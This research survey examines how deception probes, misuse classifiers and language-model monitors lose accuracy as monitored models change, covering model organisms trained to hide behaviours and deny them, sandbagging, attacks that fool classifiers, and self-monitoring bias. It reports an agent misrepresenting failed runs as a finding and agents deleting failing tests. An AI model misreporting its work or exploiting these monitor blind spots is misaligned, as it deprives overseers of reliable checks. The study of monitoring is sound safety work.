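SHADE-Arena does not show whether the probes catch unstaged deception, because instructions prompted the sabotage. The agent's activations may carry a trace of those instructions, much as in the tests of textual evidence. The design partly guards against this. Steps before the side task began count as negatives even though the instructions were already present, so a probe that detected only the instructions would wrongly flag them. But steps from fully honest episodes are also negatives, and the instructions could still help a probe tell those apart from sabotage.

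Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore added cases in which the transcript alone can't show whether a statement is a lie. The case closest to natural lying uses 90 politically sensitive questions that models developed in China sometimes answer falsely because of their developers' training, rather than because of anything in the experiment. On every model but the smallest, all four probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98. The test included only answers that the judge rated as clearly truthful or maximally deceptive, so ordinary half-truths could be much harder to detect.

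Model organisms provide a harder test. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models to hide behaviours such as inventing citations or underperforming at maths, and to deny them when asked. They kept only examples where the model's written reasoning showed that it knew of the behaviour, which is better evidence of a lie than a false denial alone. They refitted each detector for each organism, so activation drift from retraining can't explain the results.

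| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted → trained lies | AUROC, prompted → trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Linear-probe method from 2025 | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

The 2025 method ranked lies above honest answers less often, and its threshold, set on ordinary chat, no longer separated the two well. Its decisions were therefore nearly random despite an AUROC of 0.75. A language model that read the organisms' reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the lie.

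Cooney and colleagues tested whether the training or the type of lie had caused the drop by prompting an ordinary model with the same instructions about one of the secrets, the user's gender. The 2025 method and the unrelated-questions classifier did badly even without fine-tuning, so the type of lie was already a problem for them. The "did you lie?" probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop on the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuning text was largely synthetic, but it was also about hiding a secret, and there was no human-written version for comparison.

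Hollinsworth and colleagues tested FIBS probes on seven of these organism types and one of their own. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender secrets, and 0.63 on the maths sandbagger. That is a clear improvement, but the researchers kept only denials for which a monitor reading the reasoning agreed with the label. Asking the model whether it had been truthful, and comparing the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no", worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908 for the axial probe.

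They argue that the maths organism often does not believe it has the hidden goal, so its denials are not lies. After they added an example of the hidden behaviour to the conversation, AUROC rose to 0.93. In their own organism, which secretly promotes a cloud provider to enterprise customers, the probe reached 0.997 for enterprise users but only 0.75 when the model denied the goal to free-tier users. Both results fit the idea that a model's beliefs depend on the context. But any lie the probe misses could be explained away like this, so the idea needs evidence of the model's beliefs that doesn't come from the probe. The team did cross-check the maths organism with another tool that interprets activations.

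### Why the two studies may differ

The strongest candidate explanation is the kind of falsehood each study tested. Most FIBS examples contradict something in the same transcript, so the label is almost certainly correct and the relevant fact is in the model's context. Hopkins and colleagues had to infer what the model believed from a separate conversation, and some of their "lies" may have been confabulations or changes of mind. FIBS probes also did well on answers given under pressure, in a test limited to multiple-choice questions that the model had answered the same way ten times out of ten. This filter removes many cases in which a changed answer reflects doubt rather than deceit.

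The tests also involve different kinds of novelty. Hopkins and colleagues held out whole types of lie, and any two types might have had nothing in common. SHADE-Arena was a new setting for the FIBS probes, but the inserted question had the same format as most of their training data. Turning every case into an answer to a direct question gives different lies a common form, which may be a large part of why the probes generalised.

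The detectors also differ. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned the model to answer a question about itself, whereas FIBS trains a separate classifier on the model's activations without changing the model. Hopkins and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning may have replaced some general ability with pattern-matching, and they allow that methods based on activations could do better. Model size also plays a part. FIBS probes were much weaker on the smallest models, and the Gemma models had at most 27 billion parameters. But FIBS probes worked well on several model organisms of that size, so size can't explain the whole difference.

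The amount of data alone is a less convincing explanation. FIBS used about 30 times as much training data as one of Hopkins and colleagues' runs, but the Hopkins detectors stopped improving on new types of lies after a few hundred examples, so more examples of the same lies probably would not have helped. Both teams released their data, so someone could settle much of this by training FIBS-style probes on half of the 12 settings and testing them on the other half.

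### Staged lies, real honest answers

A detector can be good at ranking new lies above truthful answers and still raise too many false alarms if its training text came from a different source. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) studies detectors that help to label training data. The researchers trained a probe on text from frontier models and applied it to answers written by an 8-billion-parameter model. At settings that caught most lies, the probe also flagged more than half of the truthful answers. Training the probe on that model's own answers reduced the problem.

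Changing the dataset had a similar effect. At a true-positive rate of 90%, a probe for Qwen 32B flagged 1.9% of honest answers when trained and tested on the same dataset, but 43 to 67% when trained on a different one. If 2% of answers were lies, about half of the first probe's flags would be correct, compared with at most 4% of the second's. For Llama 70B, the share of honest answers flagged rose less, from 0.3% to between 3.7 and 14%.

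Staged lies are therefore more useful for teaching a detector to rank answers than for choosing its threshold. A developer can set the false-positive rate using honest answers from the current model, but has to check that they are honest. If the developer uses unlabelled traffic instead, and 2% of it is lies, a threshold that flags 1% of the traffic can catch at most half of them.

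## Are language-model monitors less affected by the shift?

A prompted monitor is a general language model with written instructions, so it doesn't depend on a small labelled training set as a probe or a fine-tuned classifier does. If a policy starts writing in a new style, the monitor's trillions of training tokens probably included something similar. Changes in the policy's activations don't affect a monitor that reads only text. When a better model comes out, the developer can run it with the same instructions. These are good reasons to expect prompted monitors to be more reliable on policies trained on synthetic data. But the main 2026 experiments compare ordinary models, or different ways of showing a model the same transcript, and don't vary the synthetic share of the policy's training data.

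Results from misuse detection give some support to the case for general models. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* compared specialised products with general models that were asked only whether a user's question was harmful. The general models did much better across 11 kinds of harm and three families of jailbreak. The specialised products recognised some known attack patterns, but sometimes caught almost none of the harmful questions that users asked directly. The prompted lie detectors built on the largest open models also worked well without fine-tuning.

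Developers can also use a prompted monitor without building a training set. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on its human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. The company later ran a prompted Claude Sonnet 5 over months of old transcripts. The model flagged 1,197, and staff read the 62 that remained unexplained. The number of flags doesn't show how many harmful transcripts the model missed.

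### What still comes from older transcripts

Developers choose a monitor's instructions, threshold and test cases using transcripts from earlier models. Suppose an earlier coding assistant sometimes deleted failing tests, so the developer told the monitor to look for deleted tests. If a newer assistant more often misreports its results, a capable monitor may well detect this, but the developer has no test cases for measuring how often it does.

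Replacing the model behind the monitor can also change the monitor's error rates, much as retraining a model can shift a probe's scores. Suppose the monitor gives each transcript a whole-number score from 0 to 10 and flags scores of 7 or above. If 1% of harmless transcripts score at least 7 and another 3% score 6, a new model that scores everything one point higher raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 4%.

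The policy's behaviour changes during training too. In repeated reinforcement-learning runs on a small open model, most monitors lost some accuracy at telling cheating from honest work, even when no monitor was part of the reward.

### A model that assesses its own conversations

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed by Anthropic in which the monitor changes with every release of the policy. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction, and Claude writes a compact assessment of the conversation. The assessment records whether the request was potentially harmful, the kind of harm, a priority for human review, whether Claude refused, and a one-sentence reason. Because the model has just processed the conversation, the system can reuse those computations and process only a few extra tokens.

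On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% false-positive rate. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, not with human judgements of harm.

An invented example shows how much the stronger classifier's errors could distort the measured accuracy of self-assessment. Of 100,000 conversations, 1,000 are harmful, and the classifier flags 800 of those and nothing else. Self-assessment flags 624 (78%) of the 800. It also flags 992 (1%) of the other 99,200, and these all count as false positives, but they could include anywhere from none to all of the 200 harmful conversations that the classifier missed. The real true-positive rate could therefore be anywhere from 62% to 82%. The comparison can also make self-assessment look better than it is, because it counts the two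 tools' shared errors as correct, whether both flag a harmless conversation or both miss a harmful one.

Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has found large-scale misuse that other methods missed, so some of its extra flags are probably correct. A Chinese news report on the method, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), gives the example of a group that used Claude Code to automate romance and investment scams.

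The same report shows that self-assessment requires training as well as a prompt. Anthropic first trained Claude on assessments by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct flags, correct categories and priorities close to the stronger model's. New kinds of misuse could therefore fall outside the training data. To test this, the researchers removed all examples of cyber attacks or of financial fraud from that data. The model caught nearly the same share of these cases as before, and still caught at least 80% of the fraud cases. This strongly supports the idea that a general model's knowledge can fill gaps in its training examples. Checkervarty's instruction-following probes generalised much less well, though on a different task.

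Larger models also did much better, with the share caught at a 1% false-positive rate rising from about 16% for the smallest of four models to 96% for the largest. Since 96% is well above the 78% for Fable 5, the two figures probably come from different tests. The trend supports the claim that self-assessment improves as models do. But each new model is also a new monitor, so the developer has to measure its error rates again at every release.

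Self-assessment can inherit the teacher's blind spots, as 凤凰网 points out. If the reference classifier has the same blind spots, they won't show up in the 78% figure. The method is also a weaker check on the model's own honesty than on a user's intentions, because the same model writes both the answer and the assessment.

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that a prompt that has persuaded a model to help may also affect its later judgement of the conversation. A separate moderation model may understand less, but it has not taken part in the exchange. The objection is reasonable, but a second look by the same model can still be useful, because models sometimes answer queries they can recognise as harmful. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* found that Claude 3.7 answered up to 30% of the queries it correctly identified as harmful, and Mistral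 Large more than half.

### How models rate their own work

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) measured how monitors judge their own actions. They had ten models rate actions such as code patches for correctness or risk. In the baseline, the patch appeared in the user's message in a new conversation. In the other versions, the patch appeared in the model's own earlier turn, or the model wrote and rated it in the same response.

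Models tended to rate the same action better when it appeared as their own. When they rated patches they had just written, the AUROC for telling working patches from broken ones fell from 0.99 in the baseline to 0.92 when the patch was in an earlier turn and 0.89 when it was in the same turn. If scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, a drop from 0.99 to 0.89 reduces the share of broken patches caught at a 1% false-positive rate from about 83% to about 28%.

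Telling a model that it had written the patch had little effect by itself, and the position of the patch mattered much more. Giving models more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

The bias was much weaker, or absent, when another model or a person had written the action. Developers often test monitors on stored examples from other sources, and Khullar and colleagues warn that such a test could make a self-monitor look nearly unbiased and lead the developer to set the wrong threshold. This problem remains even if the validation set covers the right kinds of action, because the monitor behaves differently on actions it has just produced.

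Self-assessment uses a similar format, in which the instruction comes straight after Claude's own response. The bias might be smaller there, since Anthropic trains Claude for the task and most assessments concern the user's request. The bias is a greater worry when the system is meant to flag something the model did, such as an unauthorised action by an agent. Showing the transcript to the same model in a new conversation would avoid the format that caused the bias, but would save much less computation.

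Models can also overrate their own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI and found that they preferred their own output to better human work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a mistake from the previous round. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

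More capable models may not be fairer judges. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse. This is only indirect evidence about monitors, because a model could prefer its own chart to a better one and still recognise that an agent had deleted a test.

### Mistakes that the monitor and policy share

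A monitor adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the policy. In coding, for example, a model might wrongly classify a library function as safe, use it, and then approve the code when reviewing it. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a code writer and a reviewer from the same family share architecture, training data and reward signal, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. This is a hypothesis about code review rather than a measured result. Still, monitors commonly come from the same family as the models they check. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, for example, describes detection systems that run on prompted or fine-tuned Claude models.

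Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied the simplest version of the problem, in which two models independently judge the same fixed claims. If the models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

share of false claims that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4% of false claims. With an error correlation of 0.36, both accept about 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to about 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 and cutting each model's error rate to 15% reduces it to about 6.8%.

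Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, ranging from 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, on five datasets. Based on their text answers, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims on average. The researchers compared model families using probes on the models' activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

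So a developer shouldn't automatically choose a less accurate monitor from another family over a more accurate one from the policy's own family. But these family comparisons use probes on fixed claims, not monitors reading a policy's transcripts. Gorbett and colleagues say errors may be more correlated when one model judges what another has written. Adding monitors may not help much either. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding by Kohli (2026) that a panel of nine leading models provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

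Synthetic data could make it less useful to choose a monitor from a different model family. The K2 Team trained its models on task attempts by Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. If a developer used Kimi K3 to monitor a K2 model, the two would come from different companies, but the K2 model would have learned partly from Kimi K3's work. The monitor might then accept wrong steps because they resemble its own. Tech Times lists a related problem called preference leakage, in which a judge favours models trained on its output. Nobody seems to have measured whether monitors miss more misconduct in models they helped to train, and a bias in choosing between answers doesn't establish that they do.

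### When a monitor reads the reasoning

Some monitors read the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. This reasoning can reveal things that a transcript of actions would not, as with the coding agent that wrote that it was removing a failing test. But it has to be legible (the monitor can follow it) and informative (it reflects what led to the answer or action). Training the model can change either property even if the monitor stays the same.

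In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how informative the reasoning of two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, was. They stopped each model's reasoning at successive points and tried to predict its final choice on multiple-choice questions. Their methods included a probe on the activations and a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, that read the reasoning so far. The monitor could decline to predict if the text didn't yet point to an answer.

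On easier questions, which mostly tested recall, the probe could often predict the answer from the start, but the monitor could do so only much later. The models kept writing steps that read like deliberation after their activations indicated the answer. On hard science questions, both methods started near chance and improved together, which suggests the models were using the reasoning to reach an answer.

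The researchers summarised this as the difference between how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy changed during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions its text lagged noticeably behind its activations.

These are differences between tasks on fixed models, not effects of retraining, but they suggest how a monitor could become less useful as the monitored models improve. A task that once required written reasoning may become easy, and that reasoning may then reveal less about how the model reached its answer. Similarly, Boppana and colleagues found that the answer was readable earlier in the activations of larger models.

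The smaller models in that comparison were trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, so their results are indirect evidence about synthetic data. If copying another model's reasoning mainly taught a model to write unnecessary steps, a probe should be able to predict the answer early in the reasoning. In the distilled models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy rose only late. This is mild evidence that copying doesn't mainly teach unnecessary steps, but the distilled models were also much smaller than DeepSeek-R1, which could explain the result. Predicting a multiple-choice answer is also very different from detecting misconduct.

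Less informative reasoning would shift the mix of cases toward harder ones, as closer answer pairs do for a reward model. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of misconduct when there is evidence of it in the reasoning and 30% when the only evidence is in the actions. If the share of cases with evidence in the reasoning falls from 80% to 50%, the monitor's overall true-positive rate falls from 78% to 60%.

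### When a monitor tracks patterns of action

Other monitors ignore most of the text and look for unusual behaviour, such as a session that opens too many files, runs commands too quickly or contacts an unfamiliar server. They need a baseline of normal behaviour. *AI-Assisted Signal Extraction and Misuse Detection in Internet Systems*, a dissertation from the University of California, Berkeley, says security work depends on how malicious actors deviate from expected patterns, and lists change as one of the difficulties. For AI agents, the baseline may come from human users or from weaker agents that did shorter tasks. No published 2026 test appears to measure how reliable such baselines are for newer agents.

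Suppose earlier sessions opened an average of 20 files with a standard deviation of 10, and the monitor flags any session that opens 50 or more, which is three standard deviations above the average. A newer agent takes on larger jobs and opens an average of 45 files with a standard deviation of 15. If the counts roughly follow a normal distribution, the monitor now flags about 37% of the new agent's ordinary sessions. Applying the same rule to the new agent's behaviour would raise the threshold to 90 files. That would remove most of the false alarms, but the monitor would no longer flag a session that copied 70 confidential files.

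Training on synthetic data can change these patterns directly, as with the K2 model that kept searching for a folder called /workspace. A language model reading the transcript might recognise a harmless mistake, but a monitor that only counted failed file searches could not. Language-model monitors therefore have an advantage over simple activity counts when an agent's habits change, if they receive enough context to interpret the new habits.

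Developers also combine the two approaches by looking for accounts with many suspicious conversations. Anthropic groups self-assessment flags by organisation each night, according to 凤凰网. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the company has also begun a public test of a tool that helps business customers spot misuse spread across many requests.

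Combining flags can greatly reduce false alarms, but it also makes the system more sensitive to drift in the error rate for each conversation. For example, a rule might send any account with five or more flags in a day to a reviewer. A harmless account with 100 conversations a day, each with an independent 1% chance of a false flag, would then have about a 0.3% chance of review on a given day. If that 1% rose to 3% after a model update, the chance of review would rise to about 18%, more than fifty times as high. Real conversations from one account tend to resemble one another, so their false flags would cluster and the figures would differ.

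## Can a deployer notice that a tool has gone stale without new labels?

A deployer can often notice that a tool has gone stale without new labels, but some failures leave no trace in unlabelled data. Suppose a coding agent writes final reports on whether the project's tests passed, and a monitor scores those reports. The developer updates the agent, and the monitor flags 20 of the next 1,000 reports. The table shows two situations that fit this result.

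| | Situation A | Situation B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports flagged | 20 | 20 |
| False reports among those 20 | 20 | 20 |
| False reports among the other 980 | 0 | 100 |
| True-positive rate | 100% | 17% |

If the reports have the same wording in both situations, the monitor gives them the same scores. Any statistic that a deployer calculates from the texts and scores will then be the same too. The only way to tell the situations apart is to rerun some of the tests, which means collecting labels. In general, with x as an input and y as its correct label,

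p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y given x).

Unlabelled data contain information about p(x) only, but a tool's error rates also depend on p(y given x).

A real update usually changes something else as well, such as the wording of the reports or the activations behind them. A deployer can therefore watch the distribution of a tool's scores, the share of old harmless prompts it flags, and how often it agrees with another tool. A change in any of these is a reason to investigate, but the tool may have gone stale even if none of them changes. Researchers have tested such checks on ordinary updates of open models and on artificial changes to the inputs, but not on models that differ only in their share of synthetic data.

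### A changed mix and changed labels

Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, compared a change that unlabelled data can reveal with one it can't. Their controlled test used models that sort users' requests by intent, so it is only indirect evidence about safety tools. A gate accepted a model's answer only if it seemed reliable enough, and was meant to keep at least 90% of accepted answers correct. Coverage here means the share of requests that the gate accepts.

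In one test, they raised the share of requests that fit none of the known intents to 30%. Only 75.3% of the accepted answers were then correct. This is a label shift, and the standard repair is to reweight the old labelled examples of each class by

weight = new share of the class / old share of the class.

For example, if such requests had previously made up 6.25% of traffic, each old example of such a request would now get a weight of 4.8, and every other example a weight of about 0.75. Reweighting with the exact shares raised the precision of accepted answers to 93.5%, but coverage was only 45.5%. With estimated shares, precision was 86.7%, below the target, and coverage was 68.7%.

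In the other test, Priye and colleagues kept the inputs the same and turned some confident correct answers into errors. Reweighting had nothing to correct, because the old and new inputs had the same distribution. Recalibrating with fresh labels restored precision to 91.3% after a 5% change, with 51.7% coverage. After a 10% change, the recalibrated gate accepted nothing.

Even with a small supply of labels, monitoring was slow to detect such a change. A monitor that labelled 5% of traffic detected only 11.3% of the 2.5% changes within 2,000 checks. If each check was one request, the monitor had about 100 labels by then, and a 2.5% change would have caused only two or three more errors among them.

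### Why the flag rate on live traffic is ambiguous

The simplest check is to track how often a tool flags live traffic. Suppose a misuse classifier catches 90% of harmful requests and flags 1% of harmless ones. If 1% of requests are harmful, it flags 1.89% of traffic. Then one week it flags 5.45%.

The share of harmful requests may have risen to 5%, in which case 4,500 of every 5,450 flags are correct and the classifier is working as well as before. Or the share may still be 1% and the false-positive rate may have risen to about 4.6%, in which case only 900 of the 5,450 flags are correct. The flag rate is the same in both cases, but a deployer could quickly tell which one applies by reading the flagged requests.

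If a probe's flag rate changes after a model update, the deployer can check whether the update or a different mix of prompts caused the change by running old prompts already labeled harmless through the updated model. The prompts are the same, so any change in the share flagged must come from the update. This test doesn't work for a frozen classifier that reads only text, because it gives the same text the same score. Stored answers from the previous model also can't be used to test how an output classifier handles the new model's answers.

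### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

A deployer can also compare whole sets of scores. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, or KS test, does this without assuming that the scores follow any particular distribution. The deployer takes a set of reference scores from a period when the tool was working and a set of new scores. At each score x, they calculate the share of each set that is at or below x. The test statistic, D, is the largest gap between the two shares:

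D = maximum over x of |new share at or below x − reference share at or below x|.

Suppose the reference scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, and the new scores are 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9.

| Score x | Reference share at or below x | New share at or below x | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 0% | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 40% | 20% | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 20% | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 20% | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 40% | 0.4 |
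| 0.6 | 100% | 60% | 0.4 |

The gap shrinks above 0.6, so D is 0.6. The last step is to compare D with what chance would produce. With only five scores in each set, two samples from the same distribution would give a gap at least this large about 36% of the time, so this result is weak evidence that the distributions differ. With 1,000 scores in each set, a gap of about 0.061 is enough for significance at the 5% level.

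The KS test gives equal weight to changes anywhere in the distribution, but a tool's error rate depends only on how many scores fall on each side of its threshold. If scores follow a normal distribution and all rise by 0.16 standard deviations, D is about 0.064 and the test with 1,000 scores raises an alarm, but a false-positive rate of 1% would rise only to about 1.5%. If instead 2% of harmless prompts moved from just below the threshold to just above it and nothing else changed, the false-positive rate would rise from 1% to 3%, but D would be only 0.02 and the test would not raise an alarm.

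### Estimating the false-positive rate from old prompts

Shire and Kim designed a check aimed at the threshold itself. A deployer runs the stored harmless prompts through the updated model and calculates the mean and standard deviation of the probe's scores. Assuming that the scores are roughly normal, the estimated change in the false-positive rate is

ratio = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁) / σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀) / σ₀)],

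where T is the old threshold, μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the same quantities afterwards. The check raises an alarm if the ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

In the earlier example, retraining raised harmless scores by 0.5 and widened their standard deviation from 1 to 1.2. This increases the estimated false-positive rate from 1% to 6.4%, a ratio of about 6.4, so the check raises an alarm.

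The mean and standard deviation use the scores of all 1,000 stored prompts, but relying on them requires assuming a shape for the distribution. The alternative is to count how many of those prompts now reach the threshold. With a 1% target, that count starts at about ten, so chance affects it a lot.

Shire and Kim compared the checks on 156 "layer cells", each a combination of update, dataset and layer. They counted a cell as damaged if the false-positive rate on separate harmless prompts had changed by at least a factor of two in either direction. The AUROC rule in the table uses Duan's criteria for a stale probe. The last method, average thresholded confidence, estimates a tool's performance from the share of items whose confidence is above a fitted threshold.

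| Check | Damaged cells caught | Undamaged cells cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Estimated false-positive rate | 0.918 | 0.898 |
| Direct count of flagged prompts | 0.936 | 0.886 |
| KS test | 0.966 | 0.543 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 0.479 | above 0.898 |

On average, about 103 of the 156 cells were damaged. The estimated-rate check missed eight or nine of these and raised about five false alarms among the other 53. The KS test missed fewer but raised about 24 false alarms. The direct count did about as well as the estimated-rate check, so a deployer could use the simpler count with little loss of accuracy. The AUROC rule was almost useless here because the updates shifted the scores without changing their order much.

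The estimated-rate check worked better on large changes than on small ones. It caught every damaged layer in one update that damaged nearly all of them, but missed most of the few damaged layers when Qwen2.5-7B went from its base to its chat version. In Shire and Kim's own fine-tuning runs, it caught 96% of damaged cells overall, but only 11% of the few damaged by training on general instructions. At the layers the researchers had chosen in advance for their probes, which are the ones a deployer would use, it caught 86%.

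The result also depends on which harmless prompts the deployer has stored. When Phi-3-mini was updated to Phi-3.5-mini, the false-positive rate on the main set of harmless prompts rose only about 1.2-fold. On a set of safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as questions containing violent words, the probe's flags more than doubled. A deployer who had kept only the main set would have expected few extra false alarms.

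Harmless prompts can't show whether the probe still catches harmful ones. To test this limitation, Shire and Kim fine-tuned a model so that the probe's scores fell for one category of harm while other scores stayed much the same. For one of three target categories, the probe caught at least 10 percentage points fewer harmful prompts in that category in three of five runs, without triggering either the AUROC rule or the estimated-rate check.

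The researchers also tried a check that used 47 to 99 old labelled harmful prompts from each category. It caught all eight cases in which the stronger version of the attack had reduced detection this much. They designed the check after seeing the attack, and it covers only categories for which the deployer has examples. But it needs no new labels, and it could also catch an ordinary update that affected a single category.

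### Watching live scores

Stored prompts can't show how a tool handles new kinds of input. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* tested a KS monitor that runs continuously on a classifier's latest scores. The experiment used four fixed misuse classifiers and five artificial changes to the prompts, including paraphrases, public jailbreaks and a switch to Singlish.

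Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 changed ones. The monitor kept the first 100 or 200 scores as a reference and compared them with a sliding window of the same size. To set the alarm level, the study ran 50 streams without any change, recorded the highest D in each, and took the 97th percentile of those values.

The monitor detected the change in 694 of 800 streams, or 86.8%. It eventually raised an alarm in the other 106, but these didn't count as detections because it had also raised a false alarm, either before the change or on a matching stream without a change. With a window of 100, the average delay was about 40 prompts, but the delay varied by tool and type of change. For example, the monitor needed 94 prompts to detect a switch to Singlish using Llama Guard's scores, compared with 32 using those of a small fine-tuned classifier.

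These results don't measure how well the monitor detects a failing classifier. The changed prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts were harmless, so even a perfectly accurate classifier would score the two sets differently and set off the alarm.

A smaller test in the study used 22 attacks with optimised strings of text that made a small classifier, DeBERTa, score harmful prompts as safe. These scores looked much like DeBERTa's scores for ordinary harmless traffic, and its monitor missed the attacks in 38 of 40 runs. The same attacks raised Llama Guard's scores, and its monitor detected them in 14 of 40 runs. The runs reused the same 22 examples, so these aren't reliable estimates of detection rates, but they show that a score monitor can miss attacks because they fool its classifier.

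The main experiment also replaced all the traffic at once. In a simulation where changed prompts arrived gradually among ordinary ones, the KS monitor caught 80% of streams only when changed prompts made up at least 20% of traffic. A method called CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, detected a 4% share after about 930 prompts. But on a mixture of chat, code and creative writing, CUSUM raised false alarms on every stream in one run and on about 7% in another, and the study could not explain the difference.

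On this mixture, the KS monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, although the prompts were harmless. Resetting the alarm level on representative traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. An alarm level chosen on last year's traffic can therefore go stale too.

### When the adaptation step does nothing

The system in the same study was designed to adapt after an alarm without new labels. It used conformal prediction, which returns a set of plausible labels for each prompt. The sets were meant to contain the true label 90% of the time, and "coverage" here means the share that did. When a set contained both "harmful" and "harmless", or neither, the system abstained.

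The adaptation step gave more weight to old calibration examples that resembled the new traffic. It trained a simple classifier to tell old prompts from new ones using the safety classifier's internal representations, then limited the resulting weights to between 0.1 and 10. For three of the four safety classifiers, the old and new prompts were perfectly separable, so every old example got the minimum weight of 0.1. Since equal weights are the same as no reweighting, the step had almost no effect, and the system gave no warning.

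The study tested this step on each of the four classifiers under three kinds of change. Coverage fell in 11 of the 12 combinations, and adaptation brought it back to 90% in only one. On paraphrased prompts, for example, Llama Guard's coverage fell from 89% to 17.5%, and adaptation raised it to 19%.

Reducing the representations to 32 dimensions made the old and new prompts harder to separate. On public jailbreaks, this raised coverage from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. The study did not test the fix on the other changes. Also, its calibration examples were all harmless and its new examples all harmful, so the correct labels had changed along with the inputs. A deployer using such a system should at least check whether the weights differ from one another, which takes no labels.

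### Asking a second tool

If two tools disagree about whether an item is harmful, at least one is wrong. So if they disagree on 12% of items, their error rates add up to at least 12%. If they disagreed on 4% last month, something has probably changed, although the deployer can't tell which tool is at fault. Both tools can also make the same mistake, so a low disagreement rate doesn't show that their error rates are low.

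Disagreement between classifiers detected attacks aimed at one of them fairly well. In the same study as the KS monitor, 49 attacked prompts got past DeBERTa. Comparing its scores with Llama Guard's caught 37 of them, and comparing its scores with another small classifier's caught 46. Random strings of the same length produced far fewer alarms, so the method wasn't simply reacting to odd text. But when an attacker optimised an attack against two related classifiers together, both missed 6 of the 13 prompts they had originally flagged as harmful.

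Another approach is to train or prompt a model to judge whether a tool's decision is correct. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested this on three open misuse classifiers and 13 datasets. For each dataset, the judge had labelled examples only from the other 12. The classifiers were right on 58 to 69% of items on average. GPT-5.4, given instructions and ten examples, judged 76 to 84% of their decisions correctly.

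That makes the judge useful for choosing which decisions to review. Smaller judges that gave probabilities could pick out a group of 37.5 to 52% of a classifier's decisions in which the error rate was 15%, compared with an error rate of 33 to 44% across all its decisions. But their probabilities were a poor guide to overall accuracy, with an average calibration error of at least 0.206. If a judge's average confidence is 90%, the true accuracy could easily be 70%. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to rank decisions, not to estimate a classifier's accuracy in production.

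A deployer can also check that a prompted monitor returns a score at all. Some reasoning models can use up their whole token allowance on hidden reasoning and return an empty answer, which the software may treat as a default score. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, three such models with a 16-token limit returned no valid scores for any of 100 prompts. One of them, o3, needed about 46 tokens to give a valid score half the time on simple harmless prompts, and about 117 on harmful prompts with attack strings. Replacing an older monitor with a reasoning model could cause this failure even if the instructions stay the same, but counting empty answers would reveal it immediately.

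### Predicting which probes will fail

These checks all come after an update. Duan tried to predict beforehand which probes would lose the most AUROC. Duan trained the predictor on probes whose AUROC loss was already known, using features of the update, such as whether it involved quantisation or fine-tuning, and of the probe, such as its layer, its original AUROC and the distance between the two classes in the original activations.

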